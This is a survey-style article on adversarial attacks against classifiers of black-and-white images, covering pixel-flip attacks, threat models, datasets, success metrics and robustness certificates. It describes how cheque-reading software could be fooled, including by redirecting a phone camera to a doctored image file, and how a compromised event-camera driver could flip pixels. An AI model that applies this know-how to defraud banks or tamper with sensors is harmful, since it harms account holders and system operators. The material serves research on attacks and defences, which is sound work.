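# Adversarial attacks on classifiers of black-and-white images

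## What changes when every pixel is black or white

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to an image, such as the digit in a scan or the gesture in a recording. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image, usually a small one, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Most research on these attacks uses colour and greyscale pictures, where a pixel can take hundreds of values and an attacker can spread a faint change over the whole image. Some classifiers instead receive binary images, in which every pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white). These classifiers are common in programs that read cheques and licence plates, and in many systems that use event cameras, sensors whose pixels each record a change in brightness as it happens instead of taking whole pictures. An attacker cannot change a binary pixel slightly, so the smallest possible change is a pixel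 flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

("Binary" refers only to the pixels here. The classifier may have any number of classes, and its internal weights are ordinary numbers.)

### The formal problem

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) present *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* as the first work on attacks against classifiers of black-and-white images. They treat a binary image with d pixels as a point x in {0,1}^d, the set of all strings of d zeros and ones. A 28 by 28 image has d = 784. The classifier F gives each class a score, the scores add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score.

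Suppose F correctly labels x as y. An adversarial example is another binary image x′ that is close to x and that F labels as something else. Closeness means L0 distance, the number of pixels in which the two images differ, and the attacker may not exceed a flip budget k. Writing F_y for the score of the true class, the attacker's problem is:

minimise F_y(x′) over all x′ in {0,1}^d that differ from x in at most k pixels.

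This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t beforehand, such as 900 on a cheque for 100, and maximises F_t(x′) under the same budget. An untargeted attack lowers the true class's score, F_y, only to change the predicted label. If F_y falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the attack has failed because y is still the top class.

Flipping exactly 7 of 784 pixels gives about 3.5 × 10^16 candidate images. A program that tested a million of them every second would need some 1,100 years. Balkanski and colleagues call the problem computationally hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, but the count alone does not quite prove this. If the classifier has two classes and a linear score (a weighted sum of the pixels), each flip changes the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other flips, so the attacker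 can sort the pixels by their effect and flip the best seven. In a neural network the flips interact, so a pixel that is useless alone may matter once its neighbour has changed, and sorting no longer guarantees the best set. Practical attacks find a good set that may not be the best. Choosing seven flips one at a time, testing every pixel each round, takes at most 5,488 trials. The SCAR attack of Balkanski and colleagues refines this approach.

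### What the attacker can observe

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which give how steeply the classifier's error rises or falls as each pixel's value changes. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Each image the attacker submits to the model is a query, which can cost money or attract attention.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides black-box access further. A score-based attack uses the class scores from each query, while a label-only attack (also called "decision-based") uses only the final label. An attacker can compute a transfer attack without querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and then tries the resulting images on the target.

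Adversarial images can transfer from one model to another because different models often fail on the same images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, measured this on greyscale digits with two networks, one trained with adversarial images and one without. The adversarially trained network misread 19.6% of the adversarial images computed on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misread 40.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained one.

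*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that label-only access is the realistic case, since deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Text-recognition software is at least a partial exception: Balkanski and colleagues licensed cheque-processing software that reports its confidence along with its reading. Access to scores probably matters more for binary images than for greyscale ones. Flipping a single pixel usually leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether the flip helped, while one who sees the score can see how it changed.

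### Why gradient-sign attacks fail

The standard white-box attacks on greyscale images start from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on image x with true label y. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

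x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)))

The sign function reduces each slope to its direction, and clipping returns any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move with a smaller step α. After each step a projection Π pulls every pixel back to within ε of its original value:

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇L(x^t, y)))

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. The paper conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

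Attacks that change every pixel slightly work because the small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear score over n pixels whose weights have average magnitude a. Shifting every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by εan. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, a value they used on digits, the increase is 196a. Flipping seven black-or-white pixels of average weight changes the score by at most 7a. To match 196a, those seven pixels would need 28 times the average weight. Clipping lowers the 196a, perhaps by half, because a pixel already at 1 cannot rise, but half would still be 14 times the effect of the seven flips.

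With ε = 0.1, FGSM can move a pixel in a binary image from 0 to 0.1 or from 1 to 0.9. The classifier accepts only zeros and ones, so the attacker has to round, which restores the original image. The same happens for every ε below 0.5. Once ε passes 0.5, every pixel that the gradient pushes inward (upward from 0 or downward from 1) flips at once. If that is half of the 784 pixels, 392 change and the noise obscures the digit, and the attacker can't flip only seven by choosing a different ε.

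PGD has the same problem. Rounding after each step erases any step smaller than 0.5, and rounding only at the end erases any total change smaller than 0.5. With ε above 0.5, PGD may push only some pixels past the midpoint, so it can flip fewer than FGSM would, but its update rule doesn't limit the number. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) raises the same objection to applying an existing attack for real-valued images to binary inputs, arguing that thresholding the result back to binary destroys the gradient signal the attack relies on.

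Many score-based attacks also face this obstacle, because they estimate the gradient by making small changes to pixel values and observing how the scores change. A classifier that accepts only binary images doesn't allow such small changes.

Gradients can still help an attacker decide which pixels to try. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in attacks on binary inputs, which is to score the candidate positions, select some within the budget, and project the result back to zeros and ones. The scores are rough because a gradient gives the slope for an infinitesimal change, while a flip crosses the pixel's entire range. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives this mismatch as the reason for checking promising pixels by flipping them. The slope predicts the effect of a flip exactly when the classifier's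 output is linear in the pixels, but in a network the slope at 0 may be a poor guide to what happens at 1.

### Counting flips

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three distances that researchers commonly use for adversarial examples. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. A fourth, L1, adds up the sizes of all the changes. On greyscale images, the same change can be very small by one distance and very large by another. For example, a faint shift of every pixel has a tiny L∞ and the largest possible L0.

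On binary images the disagreement vanishes. Each pixel of x′ differs from the same pixel of x by −1, 0 or 1, and both the size and the square of that difference are 0 or 1. Summing over the pixels gives:

L1 = L0, (L2)² = L0, and L∞ = 1 whenever anything has changed.

Each flip changes a pixel's value by 1, so seven flips have an L0 and an L1 of 7, an L2 of about 2.65 and an L∞ of 1. For a hundred flips, the values are 100, 100, 10 and 1. L0, L1 and L2 always rank two attacks in the same order, so counting flips is enough. L∞ is not a useful limit, because any bound below 1 rules out every change and a bound of 1 allows every binary image, including the photographic negative of the original. An L∞ robustness figure for greyscale images at, say, ε = 0.25 therefore has no counterpart when the attacker edits binary pixels directly.

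L0 is a poor guide to what a person would notice, though. A greyscale attack changes each pixel by only a small part of the range of possible shades, whereas a flip always uses the full range, and how visible it is depends on the surrounding pixels. Flipping one pixel in the middle of white paper leaves a black speck, while flipping one at the edge of a pen stroke makes the edge slightly more ragged, as scanning might have done anyway, yet both changes have an L0 of 1. Balkanski and colleagues found that when they chose flips purely for their effect on the score, the changes were few but easy to see. They therefore kept the flips on the borders between black and white, even though this took more of them.

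### Where binary images come from

Text recognition is the older source of black-and-white images. Systems that turn pictures of writing into strings of characters typically begin with binarization, which makes each greyscale pixel black or white by comparing it with a threshold. In their handwriting experiments, Balkanski and colleagues used a threshold of 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so values up to 127 became 0 and the rest became 1. Binarizing writing loses little, because a pixel of a scanned character mostly records whether ink is present. Goodfellow and colleagues described the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored in greyscale, as "essentially binary".

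Event cameras produce binary images in a different way. They record a stream of events, each with a time, a location and a polarity that shows whether the light increased or decreased (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*). Software turns this stream into frames by dividing the recording into short time bins, counting the events of each polarity at each location in each bin, and capping every count at 1. Büchel and colleagues divided 300-millisecond recordings of digits into 60 frames of 5 milliseconds each. Frames can also keep the full counts, but most neuromorphic processors (chips designed for this kind of data) accept only binary input, according to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*. The classifier is usually a spiking neural network, whose units communicate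 by binary pulses.

The cap has an effect like rounding. If a location already has one event in a bin, adding a second doesn't change anything, and neither does removing one of two.

When the input is a short recording, every combination of location, polarity and time bin counts as one pixel that the attacker can flip. A recording of a digit at 34 by 34 locations, with two polarities and 10 time bins, has 23,120 pixels. An attacker looking for seven pixels to flip has about 7 × 10^26 combinations to search, about 20 billion times as many as for a still digit of 784 pixels.

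Events can also be moved in time, which is not possible in a still image. Yu and colleagues study attacks that only move events to other time bins, without adding or deleting any. In the binary frames, moving one event to an empty bin takes two flips, one off and one on, but the total number of events stays the same, and a check for unusual activity would find none. Yu and colleagues count such a move as one altered event, so their budgets are not directly comparable to an L0 budget.

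### Before or after binarization

An attacker can interfere at two points, and the limits on the attack differ between them.

In the first threat model the attacker edits the binary image itself. Every pixel is equally easy to flip and the flip budget is the only constraint. This requires a place inside the system, after the threshold or the time bins, or at least a way to submit a finished image. Balkanski and colleagues note that someone depositing a cheque by phone could redirect the camera input to an image file of their choice, which they describe as easy on Android, and so avoid printing and photographing an altered cheque. For event cameras Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest a compromised sensor driver that silently flips a fixed set of pixels in every recording. (The aim of their attack is to drain the battery while the label stays correct, but a driver of that sort could serve either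 purpose.)

In the second threat model, the attacker changes the greyscale image or the physical scene before binarization. The change needed to flip a pixel now depends on its grey value. With a threshold of 128, a pixel of value 130 on the blurred edge of a stroke turns black if the attacker darkens it by 3 levels, while a pixel of clean paper at 250 must be darkened by 123. An attacker who may shift each pixel by at most 10 levels can flip only pixels with values from 118 to 137. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) proposes binarization as a defence because small changes can flip only the pixels near the threshold.

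The physical counterpart for an event camera is a light source in its field of view, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos also list. It seems weaker than the corrupted driver, because a lamp can create events but has no obvious way to delete chosen events that the scene produces, while the driver can do both.

Robustness in one threat model does not carry over to the other. A classifier that seven well-placed flips can fool may be safe from a greyscale attacker if those seven pixels lie on clean paper, far from the threshold. But a greyscale attacker who can change each pixel by up to 10 levels may flip every borderline pixel of a blurred scan at once, far more than an attacker limited to seven flips could change.

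## Test images, limits on changes and measures of success

Studies of attacks on binary inputs draw mainly on six datasets, three of handwriting and three of event-camera recordings.

| Dataset | Size of the binary input | Classes | Origin | Binarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 10 digits | Greyscale images of handwritten digits | Threshold at 128 |
| EMNIST letters | 28 × 28 | 26 lowercase letters | Greyscale images of handwritten letters | Threshold at 128 |
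| ORAND-CAR-A | About 50,000 pixels | Strings of 2 to 8 digits | 5,793 colour images of amounts on bank cheques | Threshold, much as for MNIST |
| N-MNIST | 34 × 34 × 2 × T | 10 digits | Still MNIST digits on a monitor, in front of a moving event camera | Events per time bin, capped at 1 |
| DVS-Gesture | 128 × 128 × 2 × T | 11 hand gestures | People gesturing in front of an event camera | Events per time bin, capped at 1 |
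| CIFAR10-DVS | 128 × 128 × 2 × T | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | Still photographs moved across a monitor, in front of a fixed event camera | Events per time bin, capped at 1 |

The 2 stands for the two polarities and T for the number of time bins, which each study chooses for itself.

### Handwriting

Balkanski and colleagues kept only the lowercase letters from EMNIST, a larger collection in the same format as MNIST, because reading "A" as "a" does not change the word. They then drew ten correctly classified images from each class to attack, for a total of 100 digits and 260 letters.

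ORAND-CAR-A is closer to working documents. Its images come from real cheques of a Uruguayan bank, have some background noise, and contain about 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. Balkanski and colleagues trained a model to read the cheques on 2,009 of these images and attacked a random subset of the other 3,784. The label is the whole string of digits, so an attack succeeds if the model misreads even one.

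### Which recordings show real motion

An event camera records almost nothing when neither it nor the scene moves, so recording events from a still picture requires moving the camera or the picture. Of the three event datasets, only DVS-Gesture shows subjects that were themselves moving.

N-MNIST consists of recordings of still pictures made with a moving camera. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015), in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, displayed each MNIST digit on a monitor and rotated the camera along the three sides of a small triangle, taking 100 milliseconds per side. A recording contains about 4,170 events on average. The frames are 34 pixels wide and the digits 28, and *Skimming Digits* explains that the extra room allows for the camera's movement. Orchard and colleagues moved the camera because a monitor can only move a picture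 in jumps, one per screen refresh. In an older dataset made by moving the digits on screen, they found a clear peak at the monitor's refresh rate of 75 times a second.

CIFAR10-DVS consists of recordings of still pictures moving in front of a fixed sensor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10-DVS*, took 10,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, enlarged them from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels, and slid each one around a four-sided loop on a monitor six times. The screen, which refreshed 60 times a second, also left a trace in the recordings, and they removed it by changing the events' timestamps. This probably matters little for the attacks, because a recording lasts about 1.2 seconds, so if a study cuts it into ten equal frames, each frame spans several refreshes.

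In both datasets, a flat picture moves rigidly, so the object never moves against its background. Both groups still claim their method is realistic. Orchard and colleagues argue that most objects stand still while a camera moves past them, and Li and colleagues argue that event cameras suit tasks such as watching pedestrians.

The DVS-Gesture dataset, from *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System* (Amir, Taba and colleagues, 2017), contains recordings of 29 people making 11 kinds of hand gesture under three lighting conditions. Ten gestures were prescribed and each person made up the eleventh, according to slides from the Integrated Systems Lab (2022). Some classes differ only in the direction of a circling hand, so a classifier has to use the order of events in time, as Büchel and colleagues point out.

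On N-MNIST the order of events seems to matter much less. *Is Neuromorphic MNIST Neuromorphic?* used only the first of the three camera movements for most of its experiments, and found no significant change in performance with all three. Büchel and colleagues trained an ordinary network on N-MNIST recordings summed over time, copied its weights into a spiking network, and still got 85% of the test digits right. An attack on N-MNIST is therefore largely an attack on a still digit with many more pixels. *Low-Power Dynamic Object Detection and Classification With Freely Moving Event Cameras* says that datasets made this way "do not generalize well to real-world situations". That criticism names N-MNIST and a related dataset, but CIFAR10-DVS has the same flat pictures and scripted motion.

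### Time bins and the size of the input

Studies that use the same recordings can attack inputs of very different sizes. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* divides every recording into 10 frames, which gives 23,120 pixels for N-MNIST and 327,680 for each of the other two datasets. Büchel and colleagues use 60 frames for N-MNIST, or 138,720 pixels. They cut the gesture recordings into 200-millisecond slices, then divide each slice into 20 frames for simulation or 100 for tests on a chip. At the sensor's full resolution, 100 frames contain 3,276,800 pixels.

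Bin length also affects how many events an attack must change to flip a pixel. Because of the cap, clearing a pixel that holds three events means deleting all three. With shorter bins, the same events might fill three separate pixels, each of which could be cleared with one deletion.

### Setting the flip budget

Balkanski and colleagues needed a limit that would work for images of very different sizes. Their flip budget is:

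k = (1/5) × (foreground pixels) / (number of characters)

Foreground pixels make up the writing. For a single digit drawn with 100 white pixels, k = (1/5) × 100 / 1 = 20, which is about 2.6% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

A licence plate with six characters of 100 foreground pixels each has 600 foreground pixels in total. The average per character is 100, so k is again 20. The attacker may flip 20 pixels in the whole plate, and all of them may be in one character. Dividing by the number of characters makes sense because changing one character makes a different plate. A limit of one fifth of the whole foreground would allow 120 flips, enough to erase one character and draw part of another.

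The formula does favour some images over others. A thin 1 with 50 white pixels gets 10 flips while a heavy 8 with 150 gets 30. Resolution matters too. Doubling an image's width and height roughly quadruples the foreground, so the budget for the 100-pixel digit rises from 20 to 80, but the outline of the digit only doubles in length. Since the SCAR attack has to place its flips along that outline, it has relatively more freedom on a sharper scan. (As printed, SCAR also keeps going while the distance is at most k, so it can make one flip more than the budget.)

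*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* applies the same two limits, fewer than 200 flips and fewer than 800, to all three event datasets. Two hundred flips are 0.87% of its N-MNIST input but only 0.06% of a gesture recording, so success rates at the same limit are not directly comparable between the two datasets.

### The success rate

The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. Balkanski and colleagues and Büchel and colleagues both define it this way. The restriction to correctly classified images matters because a classifier also makes mistakes without any help. If a study attacked all images and counted every wrong label at the end as a success, it would report:

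reported rate = (1 − a) + a × s

where a is the classifier's accuracy and s the true success rate, assuming that the attack leaves existing mistakes alone. The spiking network that *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* attacks on CIFAR10-DVS has an accuracy of 78.2%. An attack that did nothing at all would score 21.8% on it, and one that fooled half of the correctly classified recordings would score 60.9%. On an MNIST classifier with 99% accuracy the same mistake adds at most one point. It therefore makes weak classifiers look easier to attack than they are.

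Studies can also differ on which wrong answers count as a success. When Balkanski and colleagues attacked software that reads printed words, they counted an attack as successful only if the software read a different English dictionary word, so reading "one" as "oe" was a failure. A looser rule would have given a higher success rate for the same altered images.

Many published success rates were measured on 100 images, which leaves a wide margin of error. For a rate p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% and 100 images this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With 1,000 images, the number Büchel and colleagues used for their repeated comparisons, the interval narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%. Even a perfect score is uncertain, because an attack with a true success rate of 97% would succeed on all 100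 images about one time in twenty.

Small differences between attacks deserve the same caution. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* reports that one improvement raised its attack's success rate from 78% to 82%, a net gain of four recordings out of 100. Both versions were probably tested on the same 100 recordings, in which case only the recordings where their outcomes differed help to compare them. The evidence for the improvement is strongest if there were exactly four of these and the improved version succeeded on all four. Even then, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight.

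None of these intervals account for how results might vary with the classifier. Büchel and colleagues ran attacks with a random element five times on the same network, which measures only the variation due to the attack's randomness. A network retrained from a different starting point might be easier or harder to fool.

### Counting flips when some attacks fail

The number of flips usually varies widely between images, so the mean and median can differ greatly. On DVS-Gesture, the sparse dynamic attack (SDA) of *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* needed a mean of 1,732 flips and a median of 770. A minority of recordings that need many flips raises the mean, so the median better describes the typical recording.

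Failed attacks are a bigger problem for the median than recordings that are hard to attack. A failed attack has no final number of flips, and both event-camera studies leave such cases out of the median. This favours attacks that succeed only on easy images. One version of SDA, which examines ten candidate pixels in each round, fooled the classifier on 12 of 100 CIFAR10-DVS recordings, with a median of 12.5 flips. Another version, which examines ten more candidates in every new round, succeeded on all 100, but its median was 303.

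A simple correction is to count every failed attack as needing more flips than any successful one. The version with 12 successes then has no median, because more than half of its attacks failed, while the other version's median is still 303.

Leaving failures out of the mean can also distort a comparison between two good attacks. When the recordings had 20 frames instead of 10, SDA succeeded on 89% of them with a mean of 4,905 flips. SpikeFool, the attack of Büchel and colleagues, succeeded on 72% with a mean of 3,733. SDA seems less efficient by this measure, but its mean probably includes difficult recordings on which SpikeFool failed.

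It is also misleading to pair a success rate from one experiment with a flip count from another. The same paper lists an 82% success rate beside a median of 303 flips when it compares SDA's components. The 82% is the success rate within the limit of 800 flips, but the 303 comes from the run without a flip limit, in which every attack succeeded. The median for the recordings on which SDA succeeded within the limit must be 303 or lower.

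### Count or share of the input

Studies report flips as either a number or a percentage of the input, and the percentage can make a large change look tiny. Seven flips on an MNIST digit are 0.89% of the image, while 800 flips on a CIFAR10-DVS recording are 0.24% of the input. The attack with 800 flips therefore looks almost four times as sparse when measured by percentage.

Most of an event recording is empty, so measuring an attack's changes as a share of all pixels makes the attack look small. In the chip tests of Büchel and colleagues, the median successful attack on a gesture changed the number of events by 903, which they report as a 9.3% increase. The same change is less than 0.03% of the 3,276,800 positions in the binned recording. The percentage of events is probably the better guide to whether a monitor of the sensor's activity would notice the attack, while the raw count shows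 how many separate changes the attacker has to make.

### Queries, iterations and time

The main burden of a black-box attack is the number of queries it needs. Here too, averages over successes alone are a problem, because they leave out the queries an attacker would spend on failed attacks. For the cheque-reading software, Balkanski and colleagues give average queries and flips only for the attacks that ended in a confident wrong reading, roughly 13% of the cheques they attacked.

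The number of iterations is a poor substitute for the number of queries, because an iteration can involve almost any amount of work. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* counts an attack on binary input as a failure if it has not succeeded after 500 iterations. An attack that tries one pixel per iteration would make about 500 queries before reaching that cap, while one that tries every pixel of an MNIST digit in each iteration would make 392,000. A cap can also cause a slow attack to be counted as a failure, so the reader cannot tell whether the classifier resisted the attack or the attack ran out of iterations.

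White-box attacks also compute gradients, which requires a backward pass through the network, so each step takes more computation than a plain query. Running time includes this computation but also depends on the hardware and software. On N-MNIST, SDA took 7.48 seconds per recording with one gradient approximation and 0.95 seconds with another. The same change increased SpikeFool's time from 12.44 to 27.18 seconds.

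### What a comparable report would contain

The most useful result is a curve that shows, for every number of flips κ, the share of all attacked images on which the attack fooled the classifier with at most κ flips. Failed attacks stay in the denominator, and the median number of flips is where the curve crosses 50%. Balkanski and colleagues plot this curve and a second one for queries, so readers can compare attacks at any budget, not only the one their formula gives.

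A reader would also need to know the classifier's accuracy before the attack, the number of images and how the researchers chose them, what counted as a success, what the attacker could observe, and every limit on flips, queries or iterations. For event recordings, the reader would also need the number and length of the time bins, the average number of events, and separate counts of additions and deletions. The simplest way to supply most of this is a file with one line per attacked image, giving the number of flips, the number of queries and whether the attack succeeded. Anyone could then recompute the rates and medians under a different rule.

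## What can be proved about the number of pixel flips

Only a proof can show that a classifier withstands every attack, because when one attack fails, a better one might succeed. Balkanski and colleagues prove two existence theorems showing that some classifiers of binary images withstand many pixel flips. For a particular model and image, researchers compute a certificate, which guarantees that flipping any r or fewer pixels cannot change the label.

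### Templates that lie far apart

The first theorem concerns images with d pixels and classifiers with m classes. It says there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label under any

d/4 − ½√(2d ln m)

flips. With d = 784 and ten classes this is 196 − 30, or about 166.

The proof uses a classifier that has one random black-and-white image per class as a template and gives every image the label of its nearest template in L0 distance. This classifier is linear because, when pixels are written as −1 and 1, the dot product of an image and a template equals d minus twice their L0 distance, where d is the number of pixels. The nearest template therefore has the highest dot product.

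Two random templates differ in about half their pixels, or 392. The Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that the number of heads in a series of coin tosses is far from its average, gives a chance of at most 1 in 100 that a particular pair differs in fewer than 332. Ten templates form 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair is that close is at most 45%. At least 55% of random draws therefore leave all the templates at least 332 pixels apart, so such a set exists.

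If the image under attack is itself a template, the attacker can change its label only by making it at least as close to another template as to the original. This requires flipping at least half of the 332 pixels where the two templates differ, or 166 pixels. Error-correcting codes work the same way, storing messages as strings so far apart that a string with few enough errors is still closest to the original.

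The number of classes hardly matters because the formula depends only on its logarithm. For an image of 50,000 pixels, about the size of the cheque amounts in ORAND-CAR-A, the guarantee is about 12,260 flips with ten classes and about 11,820 with 100 million.

### Counting white pixels

The second theorem covers a typical image rather than the most robust one, but the images are random and there are only two classes. Under these conditions, there is a linear classifier for which an attacker needs at least √d/8 flips on average to change the label of an image drawn at random from either class. For d = 784, this is 3.5 flips.

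The classifier in the proof counts white pixels and returns one label if fewer than half are white and the other if more than half are, with the first pixel deciding ties. The number of flips needed is roughly the distance between the count and 392, so the proof has to show that the count is not usually very close to 392. It uses an anti-concentration argument, which shows that no single value of the count is very likely. For 784 pixels, each value has a probability of at most 3.1%, and the 13 values from 386 to 398 have a combined probability of at most 40%. More than half of all random images therefore need at least 7 flips, so the average number of flips must be at least 3.5. This bound is loose, since the true average for this classifier is nearly 12.

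### Why the theorems do not cover digits

Neither theorem implies anything about a classifier trained to read digits. The first covers only the most robust image in each class, and in the proof that image is a template of random noise. Other images in the same class may be far easier to attack. Every classifier that uses at least two labels has some image whose label changes with a single flip. If we turn an image with one label into an image with another, one pixel at a time, the label has to change at some step.

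Real digits also differ in too few pixels for a guarantee of 166 flips. Images of two different digits, one with 100 white pixels and the other with 50, differ in at most 150 pixels. An image halfway between them is at most 75 flips from each and can have only one label, so even a perfect classifier must change its label for at least one of the two within 75 flips.

The second theorem averages over images whose pixels are set by coin tosses, and images of digits look nothing like these. A digit with 100 white pixels is 292 flips from having half its pixels white, so the classifier in the proof would be extremely robust on it. But that classifier would also be useless for recognizing digits, because it would give nearly all of them the same label.

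Balkanski and colleagues conclude that no attack can come with a reasonable guarantee on the number of flips it needs. This follows because such a guarantee would have to hold for every classifier, including these. The conclusion is compatible with their finding that at most seven flips fooled an ordinary trained network on 80% of digits.

### A worst case for SCAR

An attack can also need many flips because it searches badly. SCAR usually flips the pixel that most lowers the true class's score. Balkanski and colleagues state that for some simple classifiers SCAR needs a number of flips proportional to d on most images. They say their appendix demonstrates this, but it proves only the two theorems above.

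The claim is easy to believe, though, because a classifier with this property is simple to construct, at least if SCAR may flip any pixel and not only those on borders. Suppose a two-class classifier treats ten of the 784 pixels as a combination lock with one correct pattern out of 1,024. As long as the pattern is wrong, the true class's score is

0.9 − 0.3 × (share of the other 774 pixels that are white).

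When the pattern is right, the score drops to 0.1 and the label changes.

In about 99% of random images, at least two of the ten lock pixels are wrong, so flipping any one of them has a gain of zero. Turning one of the other pixels from black to white has a gain of about 0.0004, so SCAR chooses those pixels every time. A random image has about 387 of them, and after SCAR flips them all, the score is still 0.6 and the label hasn't changed. An attacker who knew the pattern would need at most ten flips.

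This example shows why a high flip count from SCAR, or its failure to find an adversarial image within its budget, is weak evidence of robustness, although a trained network is unlikely to contain anything so contrived.

### Certificates from random flips

The most direct way to certify an image is to try every possible attack. With 784 pixels this is feasible for one or two flips (307,720 combinations) but not for many more. According to *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), exact methods that analyse the network's internal structure do not scale to large problems either.

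Randomized smoothing avoids the search by changing the classifier. In the version Lee and colleagues developed for discrete data, a program makes many noisy copies of a binary image by flipping each pixel independently with a fixed probability q. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the label with the most votes is the final answer. The certificate applies to this voting system, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network alone.

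The vote share p of the winning label determines how many flips the certificate covers. Suppose an attacker flips r pixels before the noise is added. The original image and the altered one can then produce exactly the same noisy copies, only with different probabilities. The pixels that the attacker left alone make no difference to the comparison. What matters is j, the number of attacked pixels that show their original value in the noisy copy:

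- from the original image, the probability is C(r, j) (1 − q)^j q^(r−j);
- from the altered image, it is C(r, j) q^j (1 − q)^(r−j).

Here C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j pixels out of r.

The certificate is based on the worst network consistent with the observed vote share p. This network is correct on the copies that are most typical of the original image and least typical of the altered one. These are the copies with j = r, then those with j = r − 1, and so on until their total probability under the original image reaches p. The network's share of correct votes on the altered image is the lowest possible, so if it is above one half, no attack with r flips can change the label.

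Suppose q = 0.2, the vote share is 90% and the attacker flips one pixel. That pixel has its original value in 80% of the copies made from the original image, but in only 20% of the copies made from the altered image. In the worst case, the network classifies all of these copies correctly, which accounts for 80 percentage points of the 90% vote share. The other 10 points must come from copies in which the pixel has the flipped value. Such copies are four times as common for the altered image, so they contribute 40 points to its vote share. The lowest possible vote share for the altered image is therefore 20% + 40% = 60%, which is above 50%, so the certificate holds for one flip.

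For two flips the same calculation gives only 0.30, so a 90% vote share is not enough. At this noise level, certifying one flip requires a vote share above 87.5%, two flips above 96.9% and three flips above 99.2%. Stronger noise lowers the required share. If each pixel flips with probability 0.4, a share above 66.7% is enough for one flip, but the network must classify digits in which 40% of the pixels are wrong.

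The program can only estimate the vote share. Lee and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies and take the lower end of a 99.9% confidence interval, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

They tested the method on MNIST digits binarized at half of full brightness. The certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate covers at least r flips:

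| Flips r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 9.7% |

The average certificate covers about 3.5 flips. An older method adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. It gives a guarantee in L2 distance, which converts directly into a number of flips on binary images. This method certifies an average of only 1.8 flips on the same smoothed classifier, and 2.4 on a network trained for Gaussian noise.

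### Certificates from deleted pixels

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) delete pixels instead of flipping them. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels, and the rest take a third value, "missing". The network receives white as (1, 0), black as (0, 1) and missing as (0, 0), so it can distinguish a deleted pixel from a black one. As before, the label with the most votes wins.

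The proof is short. If none of the attacker's r pixels is among the k that a copy keeps, the copy is identical to one made from the original image and gets the same vote. The vote share of any class can therefore change by at most the probability that at least one altered pixel survives:

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

The certificate holds if p − Δ is above one half.

With k = 45 and d = 784, a single altered pixel survives in 5.7% of the copies, so certifying one flip takes a vote share above 55.7%. Eight altered pixels give Δ = 37.8% and require a share above 87.8%. For 12 pixels Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11 flips. Keeping fewer pixels raises this ceiling but makes the digits harder to read, as these results of Levine and Feizi on MNIST show:

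| Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | None |
| 15 | 86.1% | 0 |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 65 | 98.1% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The medians include the misread images, ranked below every certified one, so the method cannot raise its median by discarding difficult digits. At 45 pixels the accuracy is 96.7%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, which means nearly four times as many errors. The smoothed classifier also has to run the network thousands of times to label one image.

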